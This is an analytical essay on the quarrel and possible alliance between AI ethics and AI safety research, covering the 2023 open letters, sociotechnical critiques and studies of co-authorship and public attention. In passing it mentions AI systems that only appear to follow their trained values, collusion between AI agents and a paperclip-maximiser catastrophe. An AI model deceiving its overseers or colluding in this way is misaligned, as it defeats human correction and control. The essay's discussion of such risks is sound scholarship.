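# AI ethics and AI safety as allies: the case for cooperation and its critics

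## The two camps and why they quarrel

AI ethics and AI safety are communities of researchers and advocates who study how artificial intelligence affects, or may come to affect, people. AI ethics deals mainly with harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, surveillance, labour abuse and a lack of accountability among the companies that build them. AI safety deals mainly with keeping increasingly capable AI under human control and preventing catastrophe. Since about 2022, journalists and many of the people involved have described the communities as rivals for attention, money and influence.

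### What each camp works on

AI ethics is concerned with present harms, meaning damage from AI systems already in use. An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software that exposes workers to wage theft. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, by the journalist Kelsey Piper (2022), gives a typical case in which a system trained on biased data denies a woman the credit card limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications. An ethics researcher will want to know how the bias arose, whom it hurts and who is responsible, and may conclude that the lender should not use the system at all. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the field to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology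 studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape one another.

AI safety starts from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its central technical question is the alignment problem, or how to get an AI system to do what people actually want, and many writers call the whole camp "alignment". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson retold the standard example in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given in November 2022 during a year's leave at OpenAI. An AI far cleverer than any human is put in charge of a paperclip factory, told to make as many paperclips as it can, and works out how to turn the whole solar system into paperclips. People could forbid that step, but they would also have to think of every other dangerous one, and in a world full of powerful AIs, one person's omission might be enough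 to cause a disaster. Piper similarly warns that current methods of training and overseeing AI systems may stop working as the systems grow more powerful.

For a long time safety researchers had little to experiment on. Aaronson had known of the field since about 2006 but stayed away because it seemed to him to have neither observations nor a rigorous mathematical theory that could show researchers they were wrong. He changed his mind once systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, gave them something to test. Safety researchers now study the same kind of commercial language model that ethics researchers had been criticising.

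The camps also weigh people's interests differently. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in safety research, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics research prioritizes people who already carry most of society's burdens. Part of the safety camp draws on effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with available resources, and on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

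The two camps mostly publish separately. The ethics camp has its own conference, on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, while much safety writing appears on online forums. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one camp. The significance of that figure depends on the camps' relative sizes. Random pairing would keep half of all collaborations inside a camp if the two were equal in size, and 82 per cent if one had nine-tenths of the researchers.

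The evidence on funding is patchy. Safety organisations have relied on a few very rich donors. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, and was its largest listed donor. The FTX Future Fund, which many effective altruists were counting on, collapsed in November 2022 when its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his fortune. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* calls the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) a major player, and discloses that it funds the journalism centre where Justen works. People in AI ethics complain that existential risk draws the larger share of funds and talent, though some in AI safety dispute that.

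### Piper's case against the split

Piper's article came out in Vox on 10 August 2022, when the quarrel was still mostly among specialists. She thought it was unnecessary. She wrote that researchers in both camps often work on similar problems, and that alignment is in some ways "just the problem of AI bias writ (terrifyingly) large". Society is handing more and more decisions to systems that nobody fully understands or can always audit, and lawmakers know too little about these systems to regulate them well.

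She compared the field with climate research. People who study the present effects of warming do not usually condemn colleagues who study the long-term effects, and those who model the worst cases do not tell colleagues working on heatwaves that they are wasting their time. She said AI researchers do both, and she thought the field would be much healthier if it behaved more like climate science.

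Aaronson put it more rudely three months later. He said the two communities "despise each other" and likened them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, nearly identical sects in a Monty Python film. In what he admitted was a radical oversimplification, he said ethics people worry about racist AI and greedy companies, while alignment people worry that AI will kill everyone, so each group could feel the other was missing the point. Politics made it worse, because the first group is almost all on the left, while the second has many centrists and libertarians. Aaronson wanted a single scientific field to cover the entire range of worries.

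The climate comparison is weaker than Piper suggests. A heatwave this summer and five degrees of warming next century have the same cause, and researchers on both accept the physics. But the AI camps disagree about whether the long-term danger is real, which Bristow and colleagues treat as arguably one of the root differences. Safety researchers generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, somebody will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that humans cannot control. Ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. Disputes about urgency, budgets and proportionate regulation follow from this disagreement. So do disputes about good faith, because people who think the danger is imaginary do not see those raising money to fight it as colleagues with a longer-term focus.

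Her worry that the split does harm is easier to defend. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, writing in Fortune's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), feared that infighting among people who should be natural allies made it easier for vested interests to dismiss their criticisms. Bristow and colleagues, drawing on political science, warn that once people sort themselves into mutually exclusive groups, conflict escalates more readily and there are fewer "surprising validators", people who agree with the other group on some point and so help their own group understand it. One of their examples of division undermining a collective response is the policy debate over climate change. That example is awkward for Piper's argument, because peace among climate researchers did not prevent conflict among everyone else.

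In another of her Vox newsletters, Piper wrote that she thought everyone ultimately wants a future that remains in human control, but that the disagreements about how to get there are "profound".

### The letters of 2023

The quarrel reached the general public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the proposal did not cover systems already on the market.

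A good part of the letter could have come from either camp. Its signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and called for auditing, watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm. They also asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber, outsmart and replace it. The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, all from the ethics side. Gebru had left Google in a bitter dispute over a draft of the paper.

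The four did not welcome the citation. Bender, a linguist, called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted priorities and a narrative that served the institute's supporters. She said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, responded to a different suspicion, denying that the campaign was meant to hinder OpenAI's corporate advantage.

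On 31 March the four published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They wrote that "so-called AI" is already doing harm, and they blamed the people and companies that put automated systems to use. They argued that regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The two sides disagree about what causes the danger at least as much as about when it arises. The signatories of the pause letter attribute it to digital minds that not even their creators can understand or reliably control, while the four critics attribute it to what companies do.

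A one-sentence statement followed, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced on 30 May in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The statement left out everything that had made the pause letter partly common ground. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published within a day, allowed that the chance of a future AI going rogue might have risen, but held that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. It argued that negligent or malicious people equipped with AI are far more likely to do whatever a rogue AI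 might do, and to do it much earlier.

Not everyone took a side. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, shared a separate statement against AI harms, which Gebru and some researchers at Google DeepMind also signed. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson thinks present-day harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention. In July, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate in *AI safety on whose terms?*.

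Each camp has come away from these exchanges with grievances. Ethics researchers argue that existential risk distracts from present harms by drawing away attention or resources. Some also accuse safety researchers of subscribing to TESCREAL, an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for seven ideologies they say drive the race to build general AI. Safety researchers object that their critics mock instead of arguing, for example by dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect". They also say that fixing bias alone may do little good if AI leads to catastrophe.

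### Are there two camps at all?

Bristow and colleagues set out these grievances at length to argue that the picture behind them is a caricature. They first object to the labels. "Near-term" makes people who care about bias and inequality sound myopic, though these problems will be around for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" is flattering to the other group and probably inaccurate, since failures of control could do serious damage within a decade. Using "ethics" for only one camp is misleading because longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Reserving "safety" for extinction ignores the danger that a biased policing system poses to the people it singles out. Even "existential" is ambiguous, because ethics writers also apply it to threats against the existence of a particular community.

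They find far more than two positions behind the labels. People disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and how much anyone can influence the course of technology. Answers may correlate with the two camps, but many people hold combinations that fit neither. Both the political left and the political right include people who believe in uncontrollable AI and people who don't. But both camps think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, want robust regulation, and fear that flaws built into the technology now will be harder to remove later.

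This is persuasive about individuals but less so about institutions, where co-authorship figures suggest that people do sort themselves into camps. Bristow and colleagues believe that opponents of bridge-building are a minority, but they give no count. As a precaution, they withheld several references and thanked none of their many advisers by name, which suggests how sensitive the subject was.

Bender rejects the usual picture for another reason. Her July 2023 post, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, argues that "schism" is the wrong word because there was never one field to split. The history supports her. The safety camp traces its questions to mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, AI ethics has quite different origins, and in many cases the two groups had hardly dealt with each other. But this counts against a reunion more than against an alliance, since groups can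 become allies without ever having been one field. Her deeper objection is that the safety camp has nothing to offer. Bristow and colleagues cite the same post for the charges that safety concerns are rooted in eugenics and that elites dwell on extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them.

More recent guides divide the field differently. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (September 2023) counted three groups. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) places opinion in Silicon Valley on a range from "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, to "doomers". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) records three positions that company heads set out within a single fortnight in July: Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia defended open models, and Dario Amodei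 of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. Outside the industry, the writer Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), describes "AI populists", who see AI as corporate elites concentrating their power and who protest and vote against data centres. The safety camp has divided too. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes Tegmark, who separates those who would race to superintelligence "safely" from the rest, and the post puts most effective altruists in the first group.

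A researcher who wants audits of hiring software and one who wants limits on the most powerful models are on the same side against accelerationists. That helps the case for an alliance only a little, since people can have the same opponents and quite different aims. For an alliance to work, the two camps would have to share actual problems, not just a subject. Concern about existential risk would have to leave concern about present harms intact, and vice versa. People with different moral philosophies, some of whom think the other side's philosophy is corrupt, would have to be able to work together. They would also have to want at least some of the same laws.

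## Whether the two camps work on the same problems

Piper's remark that alignment is the problem of AI bias on a larger scale is only an analogy until someone shows where the two problems overlap. Lazar and Nelson made the best-known attempt in *Science* in July 2023, arguing that technical methods alone cannot make advanced AI safe.

### The sociotechnical argument

Lazar and Nelson open their one-page essay by noting that large language models had spread quickly and that many people were looking to the young field of AI safety for answers. Big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in the field while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce and was planning a summit. Companies and governments were therefore already setting the field's priorities, based on an agenda that Lazar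 and Nelson thought too narrowly technical.

In a passage that Albergotti (2024) quotes in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, they pointed to years of research showing that people use unregulated digital technology "to pursue power and profit", which harms rights, justice and democratic government. Safety work therefore has to protect those things as well. They concluded that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it, can limit both current and potential dangers.

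This is a rebuke to safety researchers as well as an invitation. It is convincing as far as it goes, since a company could use a perfectly obedient model to spy on its staff. But technical work is still necessary, and Lazar agrees. In November 2023 he helped organise a meeting of researchers from both camps at Stanford. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), he told them that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

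Other sociotechnical writers are harder to bring into an alliance. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, which would leave many safety researchers without a goal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from past disasters in complex systems, criticizes both camps. It faults both alignment research and bias metrics for trying to perfect components, and it dismisses model-focused auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". But its own proposals include some that either camp could support, such as senior safety posts, rewards for in-house critics and honest reviews after near misses.

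### An example: whose values should a model follow?

Developers often tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model to score well with the second. Safety researchers study whether this makes the model do what people want, and ethics researchers study which people's wishes it follows.

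Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a result that connects the two questions. Suppose someone cares about several independent things but can measure only some of them, so an AI system maximises a score based on those. Under mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad by that person's standards, because the system takes resources away from whatever the score omits. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell replaced the person with a group whose members each care about something different.

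For example, three communities share three units of a resource, and the welfare of each is the natural logarithm of its share. An equal split gives each community one unit and a welfare of zero. A system that counts only two of the communities will move the third one's unit to them. Those two each get nearly 1.5 units and a welfare of about 0.4, while the third community's welfare falls without limit as its share approaches zero. The excluded community ends up far worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits of AI.

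So a standard argument for worrying about misaligned AI is also an argument for including people whom developers tend to overlook. But participants at the workshop pointed out that the result may not hold when the things people value are not independent, for instance if the system cannot serve two of the communities without also serving the third.

Two companies have tried to act on the idea. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model to follow. Anthropic's model tuned on the public's list performed as well as one tuned on the company's own list and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Google DeepMind held focus groups with members of four marginalised groups in the United States, and the resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. Valenzuela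 and Harding record doubts that requiring consensus may favour majority opinion, that private companies may be the wrong organisations to run a democratic process, and that tuning may come too late to remove what a model has already learned.

The example supports Piper's argument, but it assumes a system that pursues the values its developers trained it on. Many safety researchers worry more about a system that only appears to pursue them, and a fairer sample of voters would not fix that problem.

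### From present harms to catastrophe

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this division is unsound. In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which she calls "decisive", a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster, as in the paperclip story. Her "accumulative" alternative begins with smaller disruptions that spread through connected economic, political and military systems, worsen one another and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes permanent collapse.

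She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, after years of AI harms, none of which would be existential by itself. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because of pervasive surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

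An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, and her argument depends on a shock from which the world would not recover. She answers the complaint that such a process is too complicated to predict by saying that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and simulation. That is a reasonable research programme, but for now she has described a possible path to catastrophe without estimating how likely it is.

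Her argument also covers only part of AI ethics, since she accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. The woman's unfairly low credit limit in Piper's article matters to this scenario only if many such decisions help to destabilise something bigger, and an ethics researcher might well resent having to justify the work that way. The two kinds of risk also call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh would manage decisive risks through central control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and accumulative risks through a network of bodies watching particular sectors. She wants both, though they could compete for money.

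### Corporate power as the common cause

A more political argument is that a few AI companies choose what to build and release, with little outside oversight, while everyone else bears the risk. On this view, the concern applies whether language models are "stochastic parrots" or forerunners of superintelligence. If they are parrots, talk of superintelligence helps the companies draw attention away from the harm they do now, and even a stupid system could be disastrous in charge of nuclear weapons. If they are forerunners, the companies are risking everybody's lives. Either way, the proposed answer is to slow the companies' research, deflate the hype and subject them to public scrutiny.

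This should appeal to ethics researchers, because it blames the same people as the *Stochastic Parrots* statement did. It explains less well what safety researchers fear, since a public laboratory answerable to parliament could also build a system that nobody can control. The size of the danger matters too, because someone who expects moderate harms may decide that the benefits of AI outweigh them and want narrower rules, while someone who expects extinction will want the research to stop.

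### Should "safety" cover everything?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a research project as AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this definition, work on bias and privacy belongs to the field as fully as work on rogue AI.

They argue that this definition is the most useful one, but don't claim that people actually follow it. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and a definition restricted to future catastrophes would arbitrarily exclude much of it. The causes also overlap. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. They also argue that funders and policymakers will prevent more harm if they judge each project on its merits. They conclude that AI laboratories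 should not have separate ethics and safety teams.

Safety researchers may worry that work on catastrophe would lose its priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would no longer get priority automatically, but would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They also suspect that it won't come first, which makes their answer less reassuring. Two fields can also share an aim without working on the same problems. Road engineers and food inspectors, for example, both save lives but rarely need each other's help.

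Some safety advocates think a broad definition of "safety" would do damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. He suspected people in the field of AI bias of stretching the word to shut down work on extinction. Albergotti himself worried that if the same officials had to deal with both bioweapons and the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures, culture-war arguments about the pictures could make both efforts fail.

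Nelson replied that foundational work on AI safety had always used a broad definition, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. She added that protecting elderly people from fraud and workers from surveillance had some support in both American parties. That is a fair answer to Albergotti, but her historical claim is more doubtful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who also prefer a broad definition, find that the phrase "AI safety" has referred to catastrophic risks for as long as it has been used.

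The opposite objection comes from people concerned with present harms. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) warns them against accepting the label. He borrows an example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". This helped legitimise lawful violence, so reformers ended up modernising the police. Chen fears that campaigners who adopt the "AI safety" label will likewise spend their time on audits and risk assessments and lose the chance to challenge mass data collection or the decline of workers' power.

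Harding and Kirk-Giannini inadvertently give Chen some support, because their definition leaves out much research on power and legitimacy, which are not naturally questions about reducing harm. Chen's criticism applies less to Lazar and Nelson, because they want safety research to examine the pursuit of power and profit.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, treats safety as a "boundary object", a term that lets different communities work together without agreeing on its precise meaning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, covered both civil rights and biosecurity under that term. People can then argue about the meaning in public, as Vice President Kamala Harris did when she asked whether explicit deepfakes are not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them. The vagueness may help to build a coalition, but regulators eventually have to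 choose a specific test. Wang notes that a model could satisfy a Californian bill aimed at mass-casualty incidents and still fail the standards of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, or the other way round.

### What the research literature shows

If the camps share problems, some of the overlap should be visible in their papers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 conference papers and used keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 about safety or ethics. They called a paper "pure" if all its keywords came from one camp's list and "mixed" otherwise, and labelled authors in the same way. They then mapped who had written with whom and found that 83.1 per cent of collaboration was inside a camp. The camps had published almost equal numbers of pure papers (2,874 on safety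 and 2,959 on ethics), so a difference in size cannot explain researchers' tendency to work with their own side.

However, the method exaggerates the tendency. Authors get their labels from their papers, so people who write together tend to get the same label. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Mixed authors are also common, making up 51.0 per cent of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers. A single keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed, so this hardly means that half the field is trying to connect the two camps, but it doesn't suggest that the camps are isolated from each other either.

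Roytburg and Miller also warn that the camps depend on a handful of people to connect them. In their data, 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the camp labels at random on the same network. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people linking everybody else, as is normal in co-authorship networks, and not from the divide. Another of their tests gives better evidence of separation, with 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs able to reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

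For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each available paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions) and integration (how far it brings the two fields' concerns together). Each scored paper falls into one of four modes, depending on whether its engagement and integration scores are high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2).

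| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Confrontational papers reject the other camp's framing. In compartmentalized coexistence, researchers present both camps' concerns without working through the tensions between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, which means cooperating on shared problems while stating openly what remains in dispute. They recommend it only for research problems, and leave open whether anyone could or should bridge the communities or their philosophies.

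The 95.4 per cent of papers in the disengaged group may mostly reflect ordinary specialisation, which would make the figure less discouraging for an alliance than it appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from a topic simply being irrelevant to the paper. Someone writing about noisy training data has little reason to discuss racial disparities in lending, and their paper would score low on both scales even if they felt no hostility.

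Confrontation is more than four times as common in ethics papers, which gives some support to some safety researchers' complaint that the hostility is one-sided, but the counts are only 26 papers and six. Some of the 26 make substantive criticisms, for example that fears about loss of control assume AI systems work better than they often do. The study also leaves out social media and the online forums where safety researchers do much of their arguing.

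The counts of the rarer modes are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's classifications by hand. Their agreement with the model was initially modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them, so the later figures are not an independent check. They reviewed only 100 disengaged papers. If the model had wrongly classed 2 per cent of all the papers it labelled disengaged, it would have missed 67, more than all the bridging papers it found.

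Their survey of topics is more useful for judging whether the problems are the same. Both camps study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and how to teach systems human values, but often for different purposes. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher wants to monitor the model's internal workings. Other topics belong almost entirely to one camp. Ethics researchers study facial recognition, workplace management by algorithm and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Safety researchers study collusion between AI agents, self-improving systems and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

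The camps overlap most directly on values. About a third of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and about a quarter with methods for learning what people want, compared with a tenth of disengaged papers for each. Confrontational papers address these subjects just as often, but many of them do so to dispute that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for a machine. No bridging papers deal with technical robustness, the subject of a fifth of disengaged papers. This may be a missed opportunity, since one camp's remedy can worsen the other's problem. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups.

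The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly to bring safety and ethics work together, and its annual conference attracts researchers from both camps. Roytburg and Miller welcome it, but note that even its calls for papers tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the association's 2026 conference. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others, and tended to place less value on research with human subjects. People who attend a conference on safe and ethical AI are probably more open to such collaboration than their colleagues, so the gap in the wider field may well be larger.

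## Two objections to an alliance: distraction and ideology

Even where the two camps study the same problems, some people in AI ethics think an alliance would be a mistake. Many of them argue that focusing on existential risk distracts from present harms or takes resources away from them. Others think the philosophy behind much AI safety work is dangerous in itself, and trace it to eugenics.

### The distraction claim

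In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared talk of an all-powerful machine to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that it helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes and attacks the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' attention.

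In an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Blake Richards and three colleagues tried to explain how this could happen. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on one thing. They wrote mainly about the risk of extinction from AI drawing attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but the same mechanism could just as well draw attention away from AI's present harms.

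The distraction argument is serious, but even if attention is finite, coverage of extinction could displace coverage of an unrelated topic, such as sport, instead of coverage of biased lending. The mathematician Olle Häggström describes two possibilities in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). If the two fields share a fixed pool of attention, whatever one gains the other loses. But alarm about existential risk might also make people take AI's effects on society more seriously in general, and some of the extra attention would go to ethics.

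Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on existential risk. If articles on existential risk rise to 50 and the total stays the same, present harms get 30 fewer articles. If existential risk gets 50 articles but the total grows to 150, present harms get 20 more articles, though their share still falls from 80 per cent to two-thirds. Ethics researchers could then feel they were losing attention while getting more coverage than before.

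Häggström, whose own work is mostly on the safety side, expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that these calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. This fits the higher rate of confrontational papers there. Safety researchers are more likely to rank the risks. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, called replacement by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that people urgently need to confront bias and discrimination too. The imbalance in calls for quiet doesn't show that the distraction complaint is wrong, because a camp that really was losing money and attention would be the one to complain.

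### What happened to attention and money

Häggström cites two early attempts to test the claim. In one, Grunewald looked at how AI ethics fared after existential risk became front-page news in spring 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes. The British government's AI Safety Summit is a better example for the critics, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk.

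Google searches for most of the ethics advocates and organisations Grunewald checked held steady or rose. In a model that controlled for general interest in AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a 0.3 rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a 0.3 fall in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Grants also grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year.

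This is weak evidence, as Grunewald acknowledged. ChatGPT had made everything about AI more prominent, and AI ethics might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so any loss of interest might not have shown up by the end of 2023.

The other attempt was an experiment by Friedrich, who found that exposure to AI safety concerns made people more supportive of dealing with ethics problems. A much larger test followed in April 2025. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They had registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control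 group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact those outcomes would have.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

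| Rating of present harms | Earlier result | Result in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (adjusted p below 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (adjusted p = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (adjusted p = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted p = 0.67) |

Only the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, 0.05, after an adjustment for the many hypotheses tested. The effect wasn't especially small, given that the existential headlines in Study 3 raised the perceived capability of AI to cause a catastrophe by only 0.31 on the same ten-point scale.

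Study 3, the largest of the three with 4,800 participants, found no such fall. However, it was not an exact repeat of Study 2. Half the people in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American, and participants in Study 3 rated every statement about present harms instead of one chosen at random. On this evidence, reading a few headlines about extinction probably doesn't make people care less about present harms, though it may affect how serious they think those harms would be.

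Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, welcomed the study and said he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished effects on individual opinion, which the study measured, from effects on the groups that lobby for policy. He didn't think the worry about those groups had proved correct either, because the two camps had often benefited from each other's efforts.

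But the strongest form of the distraction claim was about money and political time, which are harder to study than opinions. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a legislator with time for one AI bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, and Grunewald had less than a year of data. Neither study tests whether years of concern about extinction change what foundations fund, what legislators work on or which field young researchers enter. Testing that would require following grants, parliamentary calendars and careers for much longer, and estimating what would have happened otherwise.

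Safety organisations now also pay directly for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content, under a media programme with a planned budget of $100,000 a month. That is about twice as much per year as the Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR. But some of the videos that safety groups back are about existing systems behaving unexpectedly, so the money may also publicise present problems.

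Some diversion might also be justified, since it makes sense to move money from a smaller danger to a larger one. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity. Anyone who dismisses the danger therefore needs to be extremely confident, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to justify such confidence.

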